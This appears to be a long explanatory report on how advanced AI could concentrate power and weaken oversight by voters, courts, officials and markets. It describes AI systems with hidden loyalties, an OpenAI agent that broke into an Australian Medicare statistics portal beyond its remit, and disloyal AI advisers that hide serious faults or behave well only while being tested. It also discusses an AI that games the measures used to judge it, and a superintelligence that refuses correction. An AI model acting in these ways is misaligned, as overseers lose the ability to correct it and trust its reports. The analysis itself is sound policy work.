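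An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the law or the public while secretly working for somebody else. A plotter could then use AI in place of human conspirators, any of whom might confess or tell a friend. Ten thousand copies of one AI system could all keep a secret that 10,000 soldiers would almost certainly leak. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of this danger, especially if they have already replaced their employees, who are best placed to notice, with AI that obeys them.

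The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A handful of officials or executives might have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion and weapons while everyone else had only weaker AI. They wouldn't need to win over experts and advisers, and they could strengthen their position until they were ready to act.

Each of these dangers depends on different conditions. A loyal workforce matters only once a state relies heavily on machines for force or administration, and people could see that happening. A hidden loyalty could be present before anyone knew to look for it, though its makers would have to get it past every test. The danger from exclusive access depends on how far ahead the leading AI project gets.

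*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains why that lead could grow suddenly. The top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger difference in ability. As an invented example, suppose some measure of ability doubles every six months. A company three months ahead is then about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If the measure doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes the company about 90 times as capable.

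The armed forces might then depend on that one company for protection, because only its AI could defend against AI of the same strength. Cotra points out that the company could train its systems to follow its chief executive rather than the chain of command. It could also keep the systems to itself and use them to develop advanced weapons. A reader named Linch replied under her post that governments would more likely nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part, giving the executive branch a great deal of control over what the systems were trained to do.

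Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, disputes that one project will end up with a monopoly. He thinks competition between several companies makes this much less likely, and that models anyone can download reduce the risk further. The near-parity that Cotra describes supports his view for now, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if research sped up as much as she fears.

A company can also resist a government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. Anthropic's refusal resembles an officer's, but a ministry can replace one supplier more easily than it can replace an army. A state that relied on a few AI suppliers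 would have far fewer people able to refuse.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This is one author's estimate, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both would happen would put the overall chance at about 11 or 12%, plus any chance they gave to the same outcome without both conditions.

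Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes in which the head of a company acts without a national leader as an ally add up to about 8%. nonplus keeps that figure low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could use force against it.

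The government-led routes have obstacles too. An autocracy would have to overcome a large hardware disadvantage. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A democratic leader allied with an AI company would have the hardware, but would face the kind of resistance that Yoon met from legislators, courts and officials. The leader's government would be working with the company, whereas it would stop a company that acted alone. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He would prefer some form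 of joint oversight by several elected governments.

Fewer than 25 people could also take control without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described one such scenario to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her example, Americans are getting rich and vote for whoever offers them the nicest material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe. Elections still take place, and the military never has to decide whether to back a takeover.

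The figures of 23% and 8% mix the author's gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Such a model can stop a forecaster from holding inconsistent beliefs, but it adds no evidence. It can also be very sensitive to its inputs. If a seizure of power requires three steps and each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 12.5%. Raising each step to 60% gives 21.6%, and few people could say confidently which of the two estimates was right for a given step. The author gives wide ranges for this reason.

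An essay in the Breakthrough Journal objects more broadly to seemingly precise estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims about the environment, want readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind such numbers and the actual steps that would lead to disaster. They think new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones. They mainly criticize the fear that AI will act on its own, and they accept that governments could use it to do great harm. Their advice to study the steps fits this subject well, because a president with obedient police is a very old risk.

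Estimates also vary greatly with the question. Another LessWrong post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the probability that the world is heading by default for stable autocracy above 50%. This outcome is much broader than control by fewer than 25 people, since an autocracy can have thousands of powerful people. Neither number is backed by a track record. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the percentages because it rests on the checkable fact that governments already have armies and companies don't.

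### Surveillance and unrest

A small group that took power would still have to keep it, and AI already helps some rulers do that. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They compared 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global news database, with records of almost three million government purchases between 2013 and 2019. When unrest broke out in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition the following quarter.

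It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because areas with a lot of protest tend to buy a lot of it. A simple comparison might therefore make the cameras look useless or even harmful. The economists instead used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually increased unrest increased it less in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The companies benefited as well, producing about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract. The economists conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

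The weather comparison makes it more likely that the cameras themselves reduced unrest, but it can't rule out other explanations. An area that bought cameras may have improved its policing in other ways, and a news database misses protests that nobody was allowed to report. The study also covers local protests under a government that was already secure. It shows that facial recognition can help such a government, but not that it could save one facing a national revolt.

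Surveillance may also change how a government treats everyone else. The political scientist Xu Xu found in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that after Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. He argues that a ruler who can't identify opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content, while a ruler who can may find it cheaper to arrest them. Citizens could therefore lose some of their leverage long before AI replaced their work.

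The same four economists found in a companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in purchases of American AI. Weak democracies matter here because they still have democratic checks to lose, and an elected leader who buys the system to deal with one protest will still have it at the next election.

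Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* (2026) gives more recent evidence of what such leaders would want to prevent. It covers thousands of businesses, unions, security forces and religious groups in dictatorships and weakening democracies since the Cold War. Opponents who relied only on courts, legislation and voting stopped the decline of democracy about 7.5% of the time, compared with around 53% when there was a broad movement of civil resistance. The gap probably overstates the effect of a movement, because people are more willing to join one when a government is already weak, but that is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold difference.

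According to Truthdig, most people who go along with such governments do so for ordinary reasons, such as their careers, businesses or safety. They change their behaviour once they see that many others disagree too, particularly if they know some of them. Surveillance could stop this early by scaring off the first few hundred protesters, so that nobody else learns how widespread the discontent is. Automation would matter later, when a clerk who has cooperated only to protect her career might stop because her colleagues have. An AI system in her job would have no career or colleagues to influence it.

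A ruler's own supporters would be at risk too. Davidson and colleagues note that a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI, and would then depend on almost nobody. The technicians and officers who helped install the system might be the last people able to stop it. If they foresee being replaced, they have a selfish reason to refuse to help while the ruler still needs them.

### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy by default?

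Michael Dickens, in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, thinks the danger is much greater than 23%. He expects superintelligence, even if it is aligned, to produce what amounts to a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. In his view, liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. He thinks whoever controls superintelligence could defeat any opposition, including an army, so nobody could enforce laws against that person.

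Dickens imagines that DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could send troops to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence would defeat them. Congress could order DARPA to hand over control, but DARPA could refuse. Democracy might continue, but only as long as the person in control allowed it.

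Most of the dispute is about whether one controller could defeat everyone else. Dickens relies on arguments from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about a misaligned superintelligence defeating humanity, and says they apply equally to an aligned one that serves a human. Readers who replied to him suggested that there might be many superintelligences, which could police one another. If rivals had systems of similar strength, the head of DARPA's programme would be one powerful person among several, and the army might have its own superintelligence.

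Another reader thought the government would notice what was coming and take control of the project first, which is also why nonplus rates company-led takeovers as less likely. Government control would stop a rogue programme head but not a president who wanted the superintelligence for himself, and Dickens's conclusion would apply to that president too.

The same reader pointed out that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, didn't use it to take over the United States. But Oppenheimer didn't command the aircraft or the crews, and anyone who wanted to rule with nuclear weapons still needed millions of people to collect taxes, police cities and otherwise run the country. The comparison with a superintelligence that could do those jobs is therefore weak, although it is a fair reminder that people who could do harm often don't want to.

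One of the two ways out Dickens sees is for AI to improve slowly enough that, at every stage, many people control it and the newest systems can't overpower all the copies of the previous ones. He doubts this will happen, because advanced AI needs expensive computers and companies have strong incentives to keep their best models to themselves. He also thinks that spreading the models widely would increase other dangers, including misuse. Some forecasts also leave little time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano was mainly worried about AI escaping human control, but a system that powerful would be just as dangerous in the hands of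 someone it obeyed.

The other way out is a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy and refuses orders to violate people's rights. It would have to refuse even its own developers, so they might be unable to correct a mistake in its design. One reader suggested first building an AI researcher that people could correct and having it design the protector. Another replied that everyone would then have to trust that AI and whoever gave it instructions instead. Dickens also doubts that liberal democracy is the best possible form of government, and a superintelligence that protected it forever would stop people from adopting a better one.

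## Can voters, courts and officials oversee decisions they cannot follow?

To hold a government to account, someone outside it has to learn of a decision, understand it, judge whether it was acceptable, and impose a consequence if it wasn't. If AI made many of the decisions, people could fail at any of these steps, even with honest leaders and regular elections. Better institutions could probably fix some of these problems, but others may be harder because theories of democracy assume that citizens can follow the reasons their rulers give.

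### How speed and ability strain each step

Suppose a housing minister gives a contract to her brother-in-law's firm. A journalist learns of it from a company register, and an auditor reads the file and finds two cheaper bids. A parliamentary committee rejects her explanation, and the prime minister dismisses her. If any of these people fails to do their part, she probably keeps her job.

Speed makes it harder to find out about any particular decision. Imagine an AI system that decides a million benefit claims a day, and 100 auditors who each check 20 of them. The auditors see 0.2% of the decisions, enough to estimate how often the system makes ordinary mistakes. But if an official had set it to reject the claims of ten government critics, there would be only about a 2% chance that the day's sample included any of them. The critics might not suspect anything either. The British parliament's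 Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warns that people often don't know AI is being used in a way that affects them. Software can record every decision, which human officials rarely do, but someone still has to obtain the records and know what to look for.

The same committee calls AI systems opaque, meaning that it isn't clear why they produce the results they do. A judge can ask a human official for her reasons and cross-examine her on them. An AI system can also give reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision.

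Judging a decision requires some idea of what should have happened instead. If an AI system proposes a tax that will raise unemployment now but supposedly prevent a worse recession in five years, a legislator who can't model the economy as well as the system can has little basis for calling the tax a mistake.

Consequences can also come too late to prevent harm. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. A court that takes a week to issue an urgent order can't prevent harm that happens within hours. It can still punish the people responsible, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the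 organisations that use their products. A legislature may also hesitate to switch off an AI system if none of the remaining staff can do the system's work.

### The Australian Medicare breach

Governments can fail to learn about an AI system's actions even when those actions are easy to understand. In June 2026 OpenAI had an AI agent researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

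Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
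| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

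OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. The government then took nine days to tell its leader. Meanwhile, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so for a time the public depended on both OpenAI and the agency to disclose the breach.

A parliamentary committee studying AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and accepted that it should have given notice sooner. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic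 both acknowledged to parliament that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. HeadTopics reports that the federal police told the inquiry in writing that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government also ordered a rapid review, separate from the parliamentary inquiry. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator that could fine AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not published the review itself, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Parliament and voters can therefore read the recommendations but not the findings behind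 them.

This was a minor breach, which Kwon called "not super-sophisticated". Once officials knew about it, they understood it and closed the portal within days. The main failure was that they didn't know, and a reporting law would only partly fix this, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it never intended what the agent did, so it could apologise for an accident. A company or ministry whose AI had secretly done what it was told would have more reason to keep quiet.

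Other countries depend on companies in much the same way. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any legal power to access AI models. Companies also judge for themselves whether their systems are safe enough, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

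### What if nobody can understand the reasons?

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a harder case, in which overseers have all the records but can't understand the reasoning. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and those of the people they rule. Voters may know less than a central banker, but they could follow her argument if they studied it long enough.

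Rost imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution would limit its powers, and people could override or dismiss it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests, which he calls dimensions.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
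|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People have good grounds to accept its authority | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might help |
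| Institutional resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

Better design might repair two of the failures, both familiar from public agencies. Subsidiarity would fail because the AI's job would keep growing. Legislatures might give it more work because it had done the first job well, or it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and win approval afterwards. The boundaries of the job would also be vague, since a treaty on carbon emissions, for example, affects farming, transport and trade. Rost thinks clear legal limits, enforced by independent reviewers, could help. Resilience would fail because everything would depend on one system, and the obvious remedy is to have several that check one another.

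The legitimacy problem comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that a government should justify its use of power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons they can't understand. Rost distinguishes between opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people can't see it, perhaps because they lack the tools or a company keeps it secret, and incomprehensible if they couldn't follow it even if they saw every step. A 200-page court judgment may be difficult, but it is not incomprehensible, because a patient reader can follow it.

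American courts have already faced an easier version of this problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use in sentencing COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were hidden only because its developer claimed they were a trade secret. The court couldn't compel the developer to reveal them, so it required warnings about the program's limitations.

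Perhaps citizens could judge a superintelligence by its results, as patients judge a surgeon. Rost considers this the most promising basis for its authority, but sees two difficulties. The AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to assess it. If its job were to shorten hospital waiting lists, for example, its overseers might welcome the shorter lists without noticing that it had also made referrals harder to get.

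### Freedom under a benevolent ruler

Some people would still object even if the results were good. Non-domination is the republican ideal that nobody should live under a power able to interfere with them at will. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master allows it, and he is likely to adjust his behaviour to avoid displeasing the master. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who did most to develop the modern version of this ideal, the slave is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he wanted and get away with it.

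A superintelligence that nobody could effectively challenge would be in the master's position, even if it treated everyone well. The usual republican remedy is to replace officials, narrow their powers or add a court of appeal. Rost argues that such reforms wouldn't be enough if the AI's power came from its superior ability. A constitutional right of appeal would offer little protection if no court could tell whether the AI had exceeded its powers.

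Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own, leave less to officials' discretion and can't be made harsher by hunger. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the officials in charge, since an algorithm could otherwise carry out its creators' wishes. Their argument works best for software that applies fixed rules, such as a program that calculates a pension, because a system that plans, bargains and interprets vague laws would itself have a great deal of discretion.

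### Would the checks all fail together?

Rost's most important claim is that checks that normally back one another up could fail at the same time. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, a legislative committee can still question its governor, and politicians can replace her when her term ends. Rost argues that citizens could not assess a superintelligence's reasons, a committee could not evaluate its answers, and a court could not tell whether to overrule it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all suffer because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the AI does.

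Suppose a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each miss 20% of serious abuses. If their failures are independent, only 0.8% of abuses escape all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three miss the same 20%, because those abuses are too complicated for a human to recognise, then 20% escape. Adding a fourth body that relied on the same human abilities would not reduce that figure.

This is a theoretical argument by one author, Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI. It can't be tested on a real case because no government has ever overseen a superintelligence. Rost raises the objection that the result may be built in, because he applies tests from democratic theory to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks do fairly well on accountability,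 while emergency powers strain corrigibility. These results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass them.

Rost may also overestimate how incomprehensible a superintelligence's decisions would be. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Few people could quickly find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If a superintelligence could usually break its reasoning into steps that people could check, the legitimacy problem would become mainly technical, and Rost accepts that the verdict would then change. But political decisions are rarely as easy to check as multiplication, partly because people disagree about what counts as a good result.

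Some checks also require little understanding. A court can enforce a rule that police may not hold anyone for more than 48 hours without a hearing by comparing two times on a form. A tenant whose rent has doubled can vote against the government without knowing which policy caused the increase, although she may blame the wrong policy. These checks could keep working when checks that require more understanding fail, as long as nobody falsifies the records and officials obey the court. Rost's argument is therefore more convincing for complicated decisions, such as how to run an economy, than for clear limits on what a government may do to a person.

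### Could AI advisers restore the balance?

If overseers need more ability, the natural solution is to give them AI too. A judge could use an AI adviser to look for contradictions in a ministry's evidence, and an auditor could use one to read all million benefit decisions instead of a sample of 2,000. These advisers would help most when they could point to something a person can confirm, such as ten rejected claimants who had all criticised the same minister.

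The judge or auditor would have to trust the adviser on anything a person couldn't confirm. The adviser would need to be about as capable as the system it was checking, or it might miss the same abuses that people miss. It would also have to be loyal to the institution it served. An adviser secretly loyal to the president could report real but trivial faults in his ministries and leave out the serious ones. The adviser would also have to simplify honestly, because a two-page summary of a 10,000-page file leaves nearly everything out.

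Advisers would add little protection if everyone used the same one. If a ministry and its auditor both used copies of one company's model, both copies could have the same blind spots, and one hidden instruction could corrupt both. Advisers from competing companies would be safer. When two of them disagreed, each could look for the weakest point in the other's case, and the legislator might need to understand only that point instead of the whole file. This works if a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If the advisers agreed because they had made the same mistake, she would have no warning.

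Auditors could test an AI adviser by hiding 50 faulty decisions in a file and counting how many it found. But people would have to invent the faults, so the test would show little about whether the adviser could catch abuses too subtle for people to think of. A disloyal adviser might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

The Wisconsin court let COMPAS inform sentences but not determine them. Rost thinks this distinction works when the AI is only modestly more able than the judge, because she can still form her own view. But suppose a judge disagreed with her AI adviser 50 times and later found that it had been right 48 times. She would have good reason to stop disagreeing, and the adviser would then be deciding her cases.

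If voters, courts and officials used AI advisers to check decisions they could not follow, they would have to trust the advisers instead of the system that made the decision. That could still be a large improvement if each institution chose and controlled its own adviser and the law let the adviser see the relevant records.

### Can voters still judge for themselves?

Voters are supposed to be the final check on a government that has done badly, by voting it out. They could fail to do so if AI became very good at changing their minds. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers found an AI system could persuade three times as many people to donate to a charity as human fundraisers could. Donations would be better evidence of persuasion than survey answers, because people have to give up money to donate.

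Even so, such a result wouldn't show that AI could swing an election. A ratio doesn't measure how many people were persuaded, since the number of donors triples whether it rises from 1 in 100 to 3 or from 20 to 60. Persuading someone to give money is also different from changing their vote. Many voters have supported the same party for decades, they talk to family and colleagues, and an opposing campaign could use AI as well. Some would ignore a campaign's chatbot, and others might change their minds back before polling day.

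An AI's reach could matter as much as its persuasiveness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of voters talk to a party's AI and 4% of those switch to the party from its main rival. That moves 0.2% of all votes and changes the gap between the two parties by 0.4 percentage points, enough to change the result only in a very close race. If every voter relied on the same AI assistant and it was just as persuasive, the gap would change by 8 points.

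The owner of a widely used assistant would therefore have more influence than a campaign that had to find people willing to talk. Hamilton argues that social media algorithms already let technology executives and foreign actors influence elections without being accountable to voters. An assistant could influence them less visibly, by giving slightly different answers in millions of private conversations that no journalist could compare.

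An honest AI assistant could help voters judge their government better. It could explain a budget to someone who would never read one, or tell a tenant whether the government had affected her rent. She would still need a way to check its answers, such as published statistics or a rival company's assistant. If the government supplied the assistant, produced the statistics and used the same AI to run the housing ministry, she would have little independent evidence beyond the rent she pays.

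## Would markets still discipline firms, and could an AI planner replace them?

Companies don't face elections, so the public relies heavily on market discipline to restrain them. Customers can leave, workers can quit, rivals can undercut a company, investors can withhold money and victims can sue. Advanced AI would probably give customers better advice, but it could take away the wages they spend, and it would weaken workers' bargaining power most. Its effect on the pressure from rivals, investors and lawsuits depends on who owns the AI and what the law makes companies pay for. Some economists think AI could replace markets by planning production directly. A planner would first have to find out what people want, and people who disliked its decisions couldn't switch to a competitor.

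### Customers with better advice and less money

A customer can punish a bad company only if she knows that a rival offers something better, and finding out takes time. An AI agent, software that can search, negotiate and buy on her behalf, could find out for almost nothing. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect such agents to hurt companies that profit from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage. An agent could compare every contract on offer, and a countdown clock on a website wouldn't rush it. It could also carry on tedious negotiations with dozens of landlords for months.

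How much this helps depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the customer brings to a website from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the website lends her. The borrowed agent may have better information about the shop's products, but it may steer her towards whatever earns the shop most. A large platform could block outside agents. Companies might respond to good agents by making prices harder to compare, or by charging each customer as much as she seems willing to pay. Price differences between sellers mostly survived the arrival of the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

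Even a perfect agent can't help a customer who has no money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People spend some of their wages on coffee, so thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it for them. If AI did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and production would drift away from what people want.

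Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme version of this. In the milder one, people stay fairly rich, but nearly all economic activity goes into projects such as building vast computing facilities for purposes unrelated to them. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive.

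Economic growth would not necessarily prevent the extreme version. If output grew from 100 to 1,000 while the public's share of income fell from 60% to 10%, the public would have 100 instead of 60. It could buy more clothes and phones, but there would be no more land than before. If everybody spent the same fraction of their income on renting land, the public's share of the land would also fall from 60% to 10%. People who already owned their homes could stay in them, but tenants could not outbid data centres.

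However, as long as the owners of AI capital are human and choose how to use their profits, production will still follow human wants, even if only those of a few people. It could stop following human wants altogether only if AI systems owned property or controlled how people's property was used. Kulveit and colleagues think both could happen. Some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and companies might let AI choose their investments. An owner who looked only at his returns might not notice that his money was building data centres that served only other data centres.

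### How much could a tax restore?

A customer who spends a government grant puts as much pressure on a shop as one who spends a wage. Goldstein and Salib accept that markets can produce too much inequality, and they think governments should correct it by taxing the rich and giving money to the poor.

Suppose the economy produces 100, of which workers earn 10 and the owners of AI capital earn 90. Assume everyone spends all their income and ordinary people own no AI capital. Without a tax, ordinary people do 10% of the spending. A 30% tax on AI capital income raises 27. If the government pays all of it to the public, ordinary people have 37 to spend, or 37% of the total.

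| Tax on income from AI capital | Amount paid to the public | Public's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 19% |
| 30% | 27 | 37% |
| 56% | 50 | 60% |

A 30% tax would therefore restore much of the public's influence as customers. If everyone outside the owning class boycotted a typical company, they could threaten 37% of its sales instead of 10%. Matching labour's current share of about 60% would take a tax of around 56%. These figures are a little too pessimistic for countries where many workers own shares through their pensions.

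But the 27 comes from a tax, not from the market, so a legislature has to pass it and later legislatures have to keep it. The owners would save 18 a year if they got the rate cut from 30% to 10%, so they could afford to spend heavily on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion. Ordinary people's power as customers would then depend on their power as voters, at a time when they might have lost most of their other leverage over the government. Public ownership of AI, or a dividend from it, would face the same difficulty, because somebody would have to vote for it and then defend it.

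### Workers, investors and the courts

Workers can put pressure on a company by being reluctant to join it. A company that many people consider harmful may have to pay more to recruit good chemists or lawyers, and some will refuse at any salary. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a company could use competent AI workers instead. It would also have fewer employees who might tell a journalist what it was doing.

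AI could strengthen workers by making it easier for them to leave their employers. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that one person with AI might do work that once took whole departments. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. A restaurant manager could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, so she could open her own restaurant. Her employer would have to treat her better if she could leave that easily. But she has this leverage only while the restaurant still needs her. If AI can run it without a manager, her old employer loses nothing when she leaves, and she has no advantage over the chain when she opens her own.

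Investors may keep their influence longer than workers, but they mostly use it to demand profits. They could use AI to read every contract and set of accounts, which would make fraud and waste harder to hide. They would also tend to favour companies that can grow without hiring people. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and individuals will stop paying for training in skills that AI may soon replace, which will speed up the replacement. A company that can fund its growth from its own profits can also ignore investors who worry about safety.

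Liability law protects people who never chose to deal with a company. If an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, she can't punish its maker by shopping elsewhere, but she can sue. Under a negligence rule, she must show that someone was careless, while under strict liability the company pays even if it took every precaution. Shahidi and colleagues say people still disagree about which rule should apply and whether the user or the developer should pay. They consider the European Union's 2024 product liability directive the most advanced attempt so far, since it covers software and its later updates.

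Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that any such rule will be enough. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that large companies move easily across borders while the agencies that enforce the law are small, scattered and short of money. Many governments also buy surveillance systems from these companies and don't want the public to examine them. Veitch also makes the more ambitious claim that autonomous AI falls outside the law altogether. An AI agent isn't a legal person, has no intentions that a court would recognise and doesn't fear punishment, so he thinks it makes no sense to call its actions legal or illegal.

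The practical argument is the stronger one. A dog isn't a legal person either, but courts make its owner pay when it bites someone. They can do the same with AI if they can find an owner who has money. Either condition could fail. Veitch describes agents that control their own funds and run on blockchains, which are records shared across many computers. A victim of such an agent might find nobody to sue. A company with $10 billion in assets can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking damage beyond the first $10 billion.

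### Would one company end up with everything?

Markets can discipline a company only if its customers can switch to a competitor, and the costs of making AI favour large companies. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap. If a model cost $10 billion to train, a company with 10 million customers would need $1,000 from each to cover the cost, while one with a billion would need only $10. The larger company could charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model. A company whose AI helped with research could also extend its lead, as Cotra fears. Some writers worry about a similar race for resources in space, where the first country or company to arrive might keep what it took indefinitely.

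Goldstein and Salib reply that early leads often don't last. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie built enormous businesses, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. In their view, the owner of a scarce resource does best by selling it to whoever can use it most productively, so ownership and profits spread. If the owner hoards it, its price rises, which gives other people more reason to invent a substitute. If a company still ends up with too much power, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

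The argument about substitutes is weaker for AI than for oil. Goldstein and Salib point out that the owner of a resource has no monopoly on new ideas for using it. Rockefeller owned refineries, but he didn't own the inventors who might make his oil less valuable. A company with by far the best AI might also own the best inventor and find the substitute first. Breaking up a company also takes time. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, in 1890, but the Supreme Court didn't order the break-up of Standard Oil until 1911. An AI company could change beyond recognition in less than two years.

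Computing seems to have helped big companies so far. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, report that the four largest companies' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the equivalent figure has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that spend more on information technology tend to grow larger, and their industries tend to become more concentrated. This doesn't prove that technology was the cause, because successful companies can also afford more computers.

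Competition between the leading AI companies was nonetheless fierce in 2026. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on an index of model ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, Anthropic had moved ahead with Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Google announced a new flagship model on 30 September, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were also releasing models.

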